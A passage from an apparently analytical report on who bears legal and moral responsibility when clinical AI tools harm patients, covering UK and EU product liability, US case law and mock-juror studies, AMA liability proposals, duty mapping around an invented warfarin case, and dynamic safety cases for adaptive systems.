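The Taskforce also considered when a developer owes patients a duty of care, such as when it knew, or should have known, that its software probably made harmful mistakes that radiologists would struggle to detect. Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for harm the system causes while acting autonomously. Giving systems more authority may therefore shift legal liability towards developers, even as it makes moral blame harder to assign.

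### Whether software is a product

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in Great Britain, but it defines a product mainly as physical goods. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify as a product but a chatbot might not. The same tumour-detecting program could therefore be covered if it came inside an X-ray machine, but not if the hospital downloaded it.

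Even when software qualifies, the Act suits it badly. Lawton and colleagues explain that a court assesses the defect as of the time of supply, so later updates and learning don't count. A "state of the art" defence can also protect producers if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, has since proposed keeping the existing defences but updating them for digital products, according to its *Product liability* page. It also proposes restarting the final deadline for claims whenever a producer substantially modifies a product, which would matter for software that changes often.

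### Medical Protection's case for reform

Medical Protection supports more than 300,000 doctors, dentists and other health professionals, including when patients sue them. It warns that its members could become "liability sinks", Lawton and colleagues' term for clinicians who absorb liability for the errors of a system they have little control over. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

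Lawton and colleagues think the clinician is the most attractive person to sue. The family needs less evidence against a radiologist than against a software company, and the radiologist's employer can afford to pay. The hospital may then claim a contribution from the developer, but it must show that the developer was liable to the patient. The supplier's contract may also limit its responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

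Doctors may feel trapped because they could face a claim for following bad AI advice or for rejecting good advice. Medical Protection wants Parliament to class AI systems as products subject to strict liability, with the EU's new law as a model. It argues that this would give developers a stronger reason to make their tools safe, make doctors more willing to use them, and protect the NHS from paying for defective software. The government welcomed the report and promised to review its recommendations, and the body that handles claims against the NHS is drafting guidance on AI liability (Pulse, 2026).

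The reform would give patients another defendant and remove the odd distinction between built-in and downloaded software. It would do less for the radiologist in Medical Protection's example, because someone who carelessly overlooks a visible abnormality is negligent even if the software was also defective. The radiologist and the developer could share the cost, but the radiologist would still be found at fault. Medical Protection has an interest in moving costs from its members to developers, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

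### The tumour case in the European Union

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. The directive applies to products placed on the market from that date, so an X-ray tool already on sale by then will generally stay under the old rules.

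Suppose the hospital in the tumour case uses a tool that reached the market in 2027. The directive explicitly treats standalone software as a product, so the family can sue the tool's developer without proving carelessness. They can rely on faults that arose after the sale, such as those introduced by an unsafe update. The developer can't exclude its liability by contract. An importer or anyone who substantially modified the software may also be liable.

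The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Medical Protection explains that a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if they are at least probable but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. That could help a family whose expert can't inspect how the software works. It might not help if the family's only evidence is that the tool missed a tumour, when it was already known to miss one in ten.

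Northern Ireland is likely to follow the new directive because of its post-Brexit arrangements, while Great Britain keeps the 1987 Act. A family in Belfast might then have a strict liability claim against the software's developer that a family in Liverpool would not have, even with the same X-ray and the same program.

The radiologist would still be open to a negligence claim under national law, and the EU's AI Act could affect how a court judges the claim. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that tells its doctors to do no more than check the AI's output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors soon accept almost all of it. If a patient is harmed, the clinic and the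 developer can blame the doctor who was supposed to supervise the AI.

As passed in 2024, the AI Act applied this duty to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until August 2028. The Act is a safety law and doesn't itself decide who pays compensation. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have dealt with some fault-based claims, but the Commission has withdrawn it.

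The World Health Organization's European office surveyed 50 of its 53 member states for *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, published in November 2025, and found that fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health care. 86% called legal uncertainty a barrier to adoption. Patients in countries without such standards may still have a claim under ordinary negligence and product law, but doctors and hospitals there have little official guidance on how courts will apply those laws to AI.

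### The HeartWise decision in the United States

In the United States, medical malpractice is mainly a matter of state law. The family would normally use expert witnesses to show that the radiologist departed from the accepted standard of care and so caused the harm. If the case went to trial, a jury would often decide it.

The closest precedent on software developers' liability may be the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out the tests, and HeartWise's staff entered the measurements into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal.

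The report described the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later, and an autopsy found an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson's death.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial court ruled against her without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling:

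| Claim | Against | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Claim fails |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Claim can continue |
| Negligence | Clinic and doctors | Claim can continue |
| Fraud | Clinic | Claim fails |

Bettelheim's (2026) article on the American Medical Association's call for legal protection, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The licence was important, but the judgment was narrower than this suggests. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules. The widow hadn't alleged a mistake in either, and had no evidence of one. Her complaint was about diagnosis and interpretation, which were the clinic's job.

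The plaintiff argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint hadn't made that claim, and her experts hadn't said so. One of them, a cardiologist, explicitly declined to criticise HeartWise. In his view, the programme suited people in their fifties, and the clinic should never have extended its use to a 29-year-old.

The fraud claim survived because there was evidence that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to take the tests. The negligence claims against the doctors survived because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. The decision therefore doesn't establish that the doctors were liable or that developers are immune. The software seems to have applied fixed screening rules, so the case offers little guidance on liability for systems that learn.

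A family suing the developer of an AI tool that missed a tumour would need to identify a specific mistake in its work, such as poor training data or a badly chosen threshold, and find an expert to support their case. If the developer had advertised the tool as catching nearly every cancer, the family might also have a claim based on that promise.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments give some idea of how an American jury might judge a radiologist. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

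| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The AI's failure to find the abnormality gave the radiologist little or no protection, but it didn't make the radiologist look worse either. The small differences from the group without AI could be due to chance. Blame increased substantially when the AI was right and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Doctors who expect juries to react this way may order unnecessary tests whenever software raises an alarm, even if most of its alarms are false.

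In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the risk.

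Participants in both experiments read brief descriptions on their own. They didn't hear opposing experts, receive a judge's instructions or argue with other jurors, any of which might change a verdict. The results are also a poor guide to England, where a judge normally decides clinical negligence cases without a jury.

### Whether clinicians are liability sinks

A doctor is a liability sink only if held liable for an error that the doctor could barely have controlled. Medical Protection's examples don't clearly meet that test. The radiologist missed an abnormality that a later reviewer could see. In the other example, a GP follows an AI's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient's recent diarrhoea and vomiting might have made a careful GP question the increase.

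If instead no careful doctor could have spotted the mistake, *Bolam* should protect the doctor, because a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. The patient would then bear the loss unless the hospital or the developer had to pay. The same error can therefore create a liability sink or a liability gap, but not both. Protecting doctors from unfair claims without giving patients someone else to sue would replace the sink with a gap.

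Doctors could still become liability sinks if courts expected too much of them. A judge who already knows about the tumour may find it easier to see on the X-ray than the radiologist did, and may underestimate the effects of automation bias or a crowded schedule. A court might also expect more understanding than any busy doctor could have. In Giorgetti and colleagues' example, the clinic makes careful review almost impossible, but a claim could still focus on the doctor.

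An NHS radiologist found negligent wouldn't normally pay the damages, but the finding can harm their career. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in serious incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Some may cope by learning from the mistake, which is harder when nobody can explain what the software did.

There is good reason to think that clinicians are exposed to liability in this way. But hardly any clinical AI cases have reached a judgment, so the claim that courts are already making clinicians liability sinks is not well founded. Medical Protection itself says that claims may take years to appear, and its examples are hypothetical.

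### Whether negligence law can adapt

Because there are so few cases, it is also hard to test the Taskforce's confidence in negligence law. The argument for it is that judges have applied the same basic questions to new technology before: what each party knew, what it could reasonably have done and whether that would have prevented the harm. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, points out that a court could hold both a hospital and a manufacturer liable for the same injury if the hospital deployed a tool carelessly and the manufacturer exaggerated its accuracy.

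This approach can still apply when a system acts autonomously. The Taskforce compared an autonomous system to a child, whose actions don't usually free a careless adult from liability. On that view, a developer that released a poorly tested system couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the system made the decision itself.

But flexibility creates uncertainty, because nobody knows the standard until a court has set it. Phillips observes that doctors, NHS trusts and manufacturers can't yet tell what care the law will require of them. Judges may look to professional guidance, so medical bodies could reduce the uncertainty by issuing it before the first cases reach court.

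Negligence law, however flexibly courts apply it, compensates patients only for harm caused by carelessness. Some software errors will harm patients even though everyone took reasonable care. To compensate those patients, a legislature has to use strict liability or a compensation fund to make someone pay even when no one was at fault.

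## Assigning duties before harm occurs

Strict liability and compensation funds help a patient only after an injury. A hospital can also assign duties before it switches a system on. Clear duties may prevent some injuries, and when a patient is still hurt, they make it easier to tell whether someone was careless.

### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

Porter and colleagues start from the template "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." People who argue about a medical accident often fill it in differently without noticing. One may mean that the company had a duty to test its software, and another that the doctor deserves blame for the death. The method requires them to name the actor, the occurrence and the sense of responsibility (causal, role, legal or moral).

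An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as an injury. Porter and colleagues mark an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk because, on their account, software can cause harm but can't hold a duty or deserve blame. Anyone who traces an injury to a "decision*" therefore has to keep tracing until they reach people.

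In a worked example, a crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and hits another vessel, killing several of that vessel's crew. Salt on the cameras had stopped the ship's software from recognising the other vessel. The analysis covers, in order, everything that helped cause the collision, the duties each party had, who might be legally liable, and who had enough control and foresight to be morally responsible. The operator couldn't steer without a connection, so the failure to steer isn't attributable to them. But they might have been able to warn the other crew, and the owner could have foreseen the danger of neglecting the cameras.

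The method can also test duties before an accident. Porter and colleagues think a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. For example, if a hospital tells a doctor to check 960 recommendations a day, the duty is clear but not achievable.

They also insist that responsibility for harm from AI must lead back to people and institutions, unless it can "simply evaporate". This is more an assumption than a result of the method, since everyone the analyst traces the harm to may have taken proper care.

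### Looking for duties that nobody holds

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for engineers to assign duties before harm occurs. A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in using a tool, what each does, and what information each relies on. It then adds those who developed the tool and draws a diagram of the connections between them all. Clinicians, engineers, and safety and legal experts go through the diagram task by task, using prompts adapted from hazard studies. They ask whether a task is missing, insufficient, incorrect, badly timed, duplicated, in conflict with another, given to the wrong person, or too much for the person who has it.

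Ryan and colleagues tried assigning duties before harm occurred with a tool they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. They found that nobody was assigned to check the outside software used to build the tool, although a bug there could affect predictions unnoticed. The training records came from many clinics over many years, so the team couldn't trace errors in them to particular staff. They proposed that the developer check the data and compensate for problems where possible.

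The review also exposed a problem with the team's own solutions. The team relied mostly on the clinician to deal with wrong predictions by talking to the patient, consulting the software's explanation and using clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues concede that this could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician with more risk than before. Giving clinicians every final check can easily turn them into liability sinks, even when the team set out to prevent that.

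There is little evidence yet that mapping duties prevents injuries. Besides the diabetes tool, Ryan and colleagues applied the method to a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, but they did so already knowing what investigators had found. Still, finding an unassigned safety task before patients use a tool is worthwhile in itself.

### A warfarin dose based on an outdated record

Suppose a 71-year-old woman takes warfarin to prevent a stroke. Her doctors check her INR, a measure of how slowly her blood clots, and aim for a value between 2 and 3. Her hospital record shows an INR of 1.7 from five weeks ago. A different clinic has since measured 2.8 and, last week, prescribed an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The hospital has not received either piece of information.

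Suppose an AI tool reads an old test result and recommends a higher dose. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and ten days later the patient has a serious bleed. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, has raised a similar concern that AI could make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete or outdated information that the physician may be unable to verify.

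The table lists what each party would have needed to do, know and be able to change to prevent the bleed in this invented case. The last column shows where the duties fell short.

| Party | Do | Know | Be able to change | Problem with the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the tool check the age of its data | How quickly an INR result goes out of date | The tool's rules and display | Missing: nobody had to set an age limit |
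| Deployer (the hospital) | Obtain results and prescriptions from other clinics | Which clinics don't send their data | Data links and appointment lengths | Missing: nobody had to look for absent data |
| Clinician | Check for recent tests and new medicines | That the record might be incomplete | The dose | Overloaded: too little time to contact other clinics |
| Regulator | Examine how the tool handles old data | How hospital records fail in practice | The conditions of approval | Missing: nobody had to test the tool on incomplete records |

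The doctor had the last chance to stop the error, but limited means of finding it. If a doctor sees 30 warfarin patients a day and spends six minutes contacting other clinics about each one, the calls take three hours. Asking each patient about new medicines and recent blood tests might take 30 seconds, or 15 minutes a day. A doctor who didn't ask deserves some blame. If the doctor asked and the patient forgot to mention the antibiotic, the doctor has a much better excuse.

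The developer could have helped more easily by showing the date next to the INR, or by blocking dose recommendations based on an old result. But either fix works only if the hospital's system passes on the date. The developer and the hospital might each assume that the other was dealing with the problem, and a contract that only requires both to "ensure data quality" wouldn't correct that assumption.

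Once the parties have filled these gaps, a similar bleed is more likely to be someone's fault. This narrows the responsibility gap but can't close it, because a patient may still be injured when everyone has done their job. As with side effects, someone also has to anticipate the problem.

A hospital could instead reduce the tool's authority. Porter and colleagues cite a proposal that health services use only AI tools that present information, without recommending anything, until product liability law changes. A dated graph of the patient's INR would have left the doctor to choose the dose, and might have made the five-week gap obvious. However, patients would lose the benefit of good recommendations.

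### Sharing responsibility for a decision

Dividing up the tasks still leaves the question of who answers for the final dose. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, propose that clinicians and the AI team answer for it jointly. They separate three levels:

- **Product.** Each organisation answers for the quality of what it supplies, whether that is data, a model or a treatment plan.
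- **Process.** Each organisation also answers for how it did the work, and keeps records that an auditor can inspect.
- **Decision.** The clinicians and the AI team answer together, because both influenced the treatment.

Patients depend on all these organisations, but Bagave and colleagues point out that no single authority oversees the whole system. Hospitals and AI companies answer to different bodies, with no clear process for handing over information between them. In the warfarin case, each organisation could pass its own inspection while the patient's new INR was stuck between two clinics.

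Bagave and colleagues hope that joint accountability will encourage the two sides to share information and discourage scapegoating. They haven't tested the framework empirically, and it doesn't settle how much each side owes an injured patient. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who read that they and the developers were equally responsible were much worse at judging their own accuracy. A hospital that adopts joint accountability should therefore still assign each task to a named person.

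Two proposals from philosophy offer different reasons for sharing responsibility. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that it is unjust to leave clinicians with all the responsibility when a company designed its software to influence their decisions. They think both should share moral responsibility, partly according to what each could foresee. Lang and colleagues start with cases in which nobody deserves blame, and want the people and organisations involved to volunteer for some moral responsibility anyway.

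In the case of the patient with the bleed, the developer could almost certainly have foreseen that hospital records would be out of date. Smith and colleagues' approach therefore suggests that it shares responsibility, whether or not it agreed to. Lang and colleagues' proposal is more useful if nobody could have foreseen the cause. The developer and the hospital would then take responsibility for explaining the injury and preventing another, even though neither was at fault.

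### Whether accepting responsibility makes someone blameworthy

Accepting a duty to do something is different from accepting responsibility for how things turn out. A developer that agrees to check the age of every INR result but neglects to do so deserves blame, partly because others relied on the promise. If it carries out the checks properly, it has kept its promise, even if a patient bleeds for some other reason.

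Accepting responsibility for the outcome is different, because doing so doesn't give anyone control or foresight. If a hospital announces that it takes responsibility for every injury its AI causes, it becomes answerable for those injuries and owes patients an explanation, and perhaps an apology and compensation. But the announcement doesn't make the hospital blameworthy for injuries that couldn't have been foreseen.

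Lang and colleagues' proposal is therefore more modest than it may first appear, because it leaves the gap in blame open. It can still give patients much of what they want. After the warfarin injury, the family may care more about learning what happened and knowing that the hospital has fixed the data link than about finding someone to blame.

The acceptance also has to be voluntary. A junior doctor who must tick "I take full responsibility for this dose" before the software will continue has little choice. The tick makes the doctor easier to blame, but it doesn't make the patient safer, because it doesn't give the doctor more time or better information.

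### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA has moved from studying liability to asking for new laws. A 2018 policy committed it to exploring legal questions about AI, including liability. In its later AI principles, the AMA sought to limit physicians' liability within "current legal approaches". In autumn 2026, it issued two frameworks and adopted a policy that calls for legislation.

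The first framework, released on 13 October, covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, as Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, health care providers should ask what the AI does, what evidence shows it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. They should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

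These criteria closely match the control and epistemic conditions for moral blame. A hospital that used them to ask who knew about the warfarin tool's missing data, and who could fix it, would probably have found the unassigned duties. The framework is voluntary, but the AMA plans to use its questions to guide work on liability, licensing and regulation, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

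On 29 October the AMA set out in more detail the distinct responsibilities that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI should bear (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It presented this liability framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The AMA argues that physicians have too little control over how AI is built and introduced to be the safeguard against every harmful error (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

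The AMA's House of Delegates adopted the policy on 9 November. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe its main demands:

- Physicians should have legal protection when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- They should also have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.
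- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it makes a harmful error.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

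The demand about mandatory tools is the easiest to defend. A doctor who has to use the warfarin tool can't avoid its weaknesses by choosing another one, but the hospital that chose it could have asked for better evidence. The doctor can still reject the tool's advice, though. A doctor who raises the dose despite knowing about the new antibiotic is careless, even if the hospital chose the tool.

Disclosing a tool's weak points would also help, because a hospital can't give its doctors enough time to check them if it doesn't know what they are. Disclosure would make ignorance a weaker excuse for the hospital, and for any doctor who received the information and had time to read it.

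Full protection for physicians is harder to justify. Suppose a tool correctly warns that a patient's dose is dangerous, and a doctor dismisses the warning without reading it. The software isn't defective, so the patient can't recover damages from its maker. If the law also protected the doctor for declining the recommendation, the patient might get nothing. The October framework would hold this doctor accountable, because the doctor had the authority and ability to prevent the harm. Legislators could resolve the conflict by protecting only doctors who made a reasonable judgement.

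The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others. Its argument about control still deserves an answer, as do the objections of the organisations that would have to pay.

### Vendor contracts

A contract can undo the division of liability that a court or legislature has made. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards the warfarin patient $1 million and finds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million.

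The AMA's liability framework targets vendor indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). When such a clause makes the hospital pay for harm that was mostly the developer's fault, the patient receives the same amount as long as the hospital can afford it, but the developer loses a financial reason to correct its software.

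A vendor can also indemnify the hospital, which may be sensible if the vendor understands the risk better. A hospital might knowingly accept more risk in return for a lower price. The danger is greatest for a small clinic that needs the software and can't negotiate. In Medical Brief, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that companies and hospitals may blame each other after an injury and may already have reallocated liability by contract. A patient who can't see the contract may struggle to understand why nobody will settle.

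### What hospitals, device makers and AI developers want

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs, because its opacity makes flaws hard to identify. This argument is fair for faults inside a model but much less convincing for the warfarin injury, since the hospital knew which clinics sent it data and the developer may not have.

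AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The maker of a low-risk scheduling tool could reasonably object to facing the same checks as the maker of a tool that doses anticoagulants. But if hospitals leave monitoring to manufacturers, and manufacturers do only what regulators require, a fault may go unnoticed for a long time. FDA requirements also can't cover every tool, because the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

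Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that many AI companies and trade associations fear that pushing liability onto doctors would "kill the market", because doctors and hospitals would be reluctant to buy the products. Bagave and colleagues cite an opposite worry, that making developers legally accountable for AI decisions could discourage institutions from using AI.

Guidance may increase hospitals' legal risk even without a new law. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in *JAMA*, considers recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. A doctor who is sued could cite these recommendations to argue that the hospital was responsible. A large teaching hospital may have staff who can test software before buying it, but a rural hospital that can't follow the guidance may have to choose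 between accepting the legal risk and going without the software.

### Who answers for an agent

The dispute becomes more serious when an agent acts inside a hospital. If the warfarin tool could change a dose, send it to the pharmacy and book the next blood test by itself, no doctor would see the recommendation, so nobody would ask the patient about new medicines. The clinician's row in the table would be empty, and someone would have to take over the duties listed there.

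The hospital and the developer each control part of what the agent does, so either could rightly point to the other's role. The developer built the model and can change its behaviour with an update, and the hospital connected the agent to incomplete records and gave it permission to change doses. The hospital should therefore answer for what it allows the agent to do and for the information it supplies, and the developer for how the agent behaves within those limits. Neither should be able to change its part without telling the other.

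This division works only if the hospital can see what the agent does. The hospital has real control if it can inspect a log of every dose change and withdraw the agent's permission immediately. If the contract allows neither, the hospital is in much the same position as a doctor who approves advice without being able to check it, and more of the responsibility belongs with the developer.

According to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026), California will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. KFF reports that one of the state's laws requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. This requirement protects a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation, but it is harder to apply to an agent that changes a dose before any doctor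 has formed a judgement.

### Should liability follow the ability to prevent harm?

An AMA attorney quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* states the principle behind much of this, that whoever is best placed to manage the risk of poor AI performance should carry the liability. The warfarin example, with invented figures, can show how well this principle works. Suppose outdated records lead to ten serious bleeds a year across all the hospitals that use the tool, and each bleed costs $100,000.

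| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost | Bleeds prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withhold advice if the INR is too old | $150,000 | 7 | $550,000 |
| Hospitals | Connect to other clinics' records | $400,000 | 6 | $200,000 |
| Clinicians | Contact other clinics about every patient | $750,000 | 5 | −$250,000 |

The principle puts liability on the developer. Facing $1 million in claims, the developer would spend $150,000 to prevent seven bleeds and pay $300,000 for the other three. Clinicians facing the same claims would save money by not making the calls, which would cost $750,000 and avoid only $500,000 in damages. Making clinicians liable might therefore prevent no bleeds, though some clinicians would probably still make calls out of conscience or fear.

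The ability to prevent harm is often shared. The developer's measure works only if hospitals send the date of each INR result. A court that looks for a single best-placed party will therefore overlook the other party's role. It would do better to find out which task failed, and hold the hospital liable if it sent no date and the developer liable if its software ignored one. A list of duties drawn up beforehand makes the failed task much easier to identify.

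The principle also has to cover what a company could have learned or controlled at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its liability by keeping no records of its tool's mistakes.

Liability can also make a developer too cautious. If a developer must pay for bleeds that follow its tool's advice, but not for strokes in patients for whom the tool declined to give any, it could cut its costs by having the tool reject every INR more than a day old. Doctors would then have to work out most doses without the tool, and some patients might get too little warfarin. It is therefore useful that Porter and colleagues count an AI system's omissions as occurrences, although a patient may find it hard to prove that missing advice caused a stroke.

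Small developers are the hardest case. A company with $500,000 in assets that causes a $2 million injury can pay only a quarter of the damages, and has less reason to prevent injuries it cannot fully pay for. The compulsory insurance the AMA wants would protect the patient, and an insurer might insist on better testing before offering cover.

Compulsory insurance can favour large companies. If the cheapest policy costs $100,000 a year, a developer with five hospital customers has to recover $20,000 from each, while one with 500 customers needs only $200 from each. The larger company will probably pay a higher premium, but the minimum cost still matters less to it. Some small companies might leave the market, including those that make tools for rare diseases. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by matching the required cover to the harm a product could do, so that the maker of an acne app doesn't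 need the same policy as the maker of an agent that changes warfarin doses.

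## Safety assurance for systems whose powers grow

Before a hospital uses a system, it needs to know whether the system is safe enough. Engineers show this with a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anyone who wants to widen the system's authority has to make the argument again.

### From intended use to evidence

The developers normally write the safety case. For the warfarin tool in the earlier example, it might contain these steps:

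1. **Intended use.** The tool recommends warfarin doses for adult outpatients, and a doctor approves each dose.
2. **Hazards.** The tool might recommend a higher dose because of an outdated INR result, and the patient might bleed.
3. **Controls.** The tool gives no advice if the latest INR is more than seven days old, and the doctor asks every patient about new medicines.
4. **Evidence.** Engineers give the tool records with old, missing and wrongly dated results and check that it gives no advice. Observers in the clinic count how often doctors ask about new medicines.

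Writing the argument down makes it easier to challenge. For example, a hospital engineer may notice that the third step assumes the hospital's system passes on INR dates. Habli and colleagues cite the Health Foundation, a British charity, for the view that a safety case helps expose unstated assumptions.

They also complain that developers often check only technical properties, such as whether a model still works on data it wasn't trained on, without working out what a failure would do to patients. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is meant to prevent this. Engineers using it trace each requirement on the learned model back to a hazard in the wider system.

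### Why a case written before deployment goes out of date

Most safety cases are static, meaning that developers finish them before anyone uses the system. Suppose the warfarin tool's safety case allows up to 30 harmful doses in every 10,000. The tool is wrong 1% of the time and doctors catch 80% of its errors, so the expected number is 20. A year later the software is the same, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 60% of its errors. The expected number of harmful doses is now 40, which is over the limit.

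If the hospital then lets the tool send doses straight to the pharmacy, the evidence about doctors' checks no longer applies, and the expected number rises to 100. An update can also undermine the safety case, because the engineers tested the old version.

A system can also change the conditions it was tested in. If the AI Clinician led doctors to give less fluid, later patients in a given state would have been treated differently from the patients in its training records, and the probabilities learned from those records might no longer hold. Habli and colleagues think this kind of feedback is typical of adaptive systems.

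### Revising the case with data from use

Habli and colleagues therefore want a dynamic model of assurance. Developers would accept that they can't settle every safety question during design, and would keep updating their risk estimates with data from practice. The data would cover how much clinicians rely on the system, how it has changed their work, and how clinicians, patients and the software adapt to one another. Habli and colleagues also want some consensus before deployment on how much loss of control and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

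Burton and colleagues suggest that machine learning could process the operational data and show whether the original case was accurate. Researchers had done some initial work on this for treating an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. Burton and colleagues call their proposals largely aspirational and expect automatic updating to work best for the semantic gap. That expectation seems right, since hospital data can show that a tool is missing something important but not who deserves blame.

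Habli and colleagues' argument suggests that the developer and the hospital should reopen the safety case whenever they change something it depends on, or when new data contradict one of its assumptions. Habli and colleagues don't list these triggers themselves.

| Assumption about the warfarin tool | What should trigger a revision |
|---|---|
| Engineers tested this version | Any update, including one to another company's model inside the tool |
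| Patients resemble those in the tests | A new clinic, age group or type of patient |
| Records are complete enough | More missing or late INR results |
| Doctors catch 80% of wrong doses | A lower share in an audit |
| A doctor approves every dose | Any power to act without approval |
| Serious bleeds stay below a set rate | More bleeds than the case allows |

Frequent revision could let a developer loosen safety limits to fit bad results. A developer who finds 40 harmful doses instead of 20, for example, could raise the limit to 50 and call the safety case up to date. The hospital should therefore set the limits in advance, and someone other than the developer should have to approve any change.

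### Teaching the AI Clinician to avoid four hazards

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia, Habli, Komorowski and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that learned its doses from old records. Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so the researchers couldn't define a correct dose. Instead, clinical experts described four situations in which a dose looked clearly too low or too high.

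The team searched 984,269 data points from the Boston records for these situations. Blood pressure in the table is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to a patient's fluid level. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | How often clinicians made the unsafe decision |
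|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL an hour or less | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 3% |
| C | Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Blood pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

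Scenario D is close to Habli and colleagues' example of a patient who is already overloaded with fluid. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. In scenarios A, B and D, the original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians did, but the difference in scenario C wasn't statistically significant.

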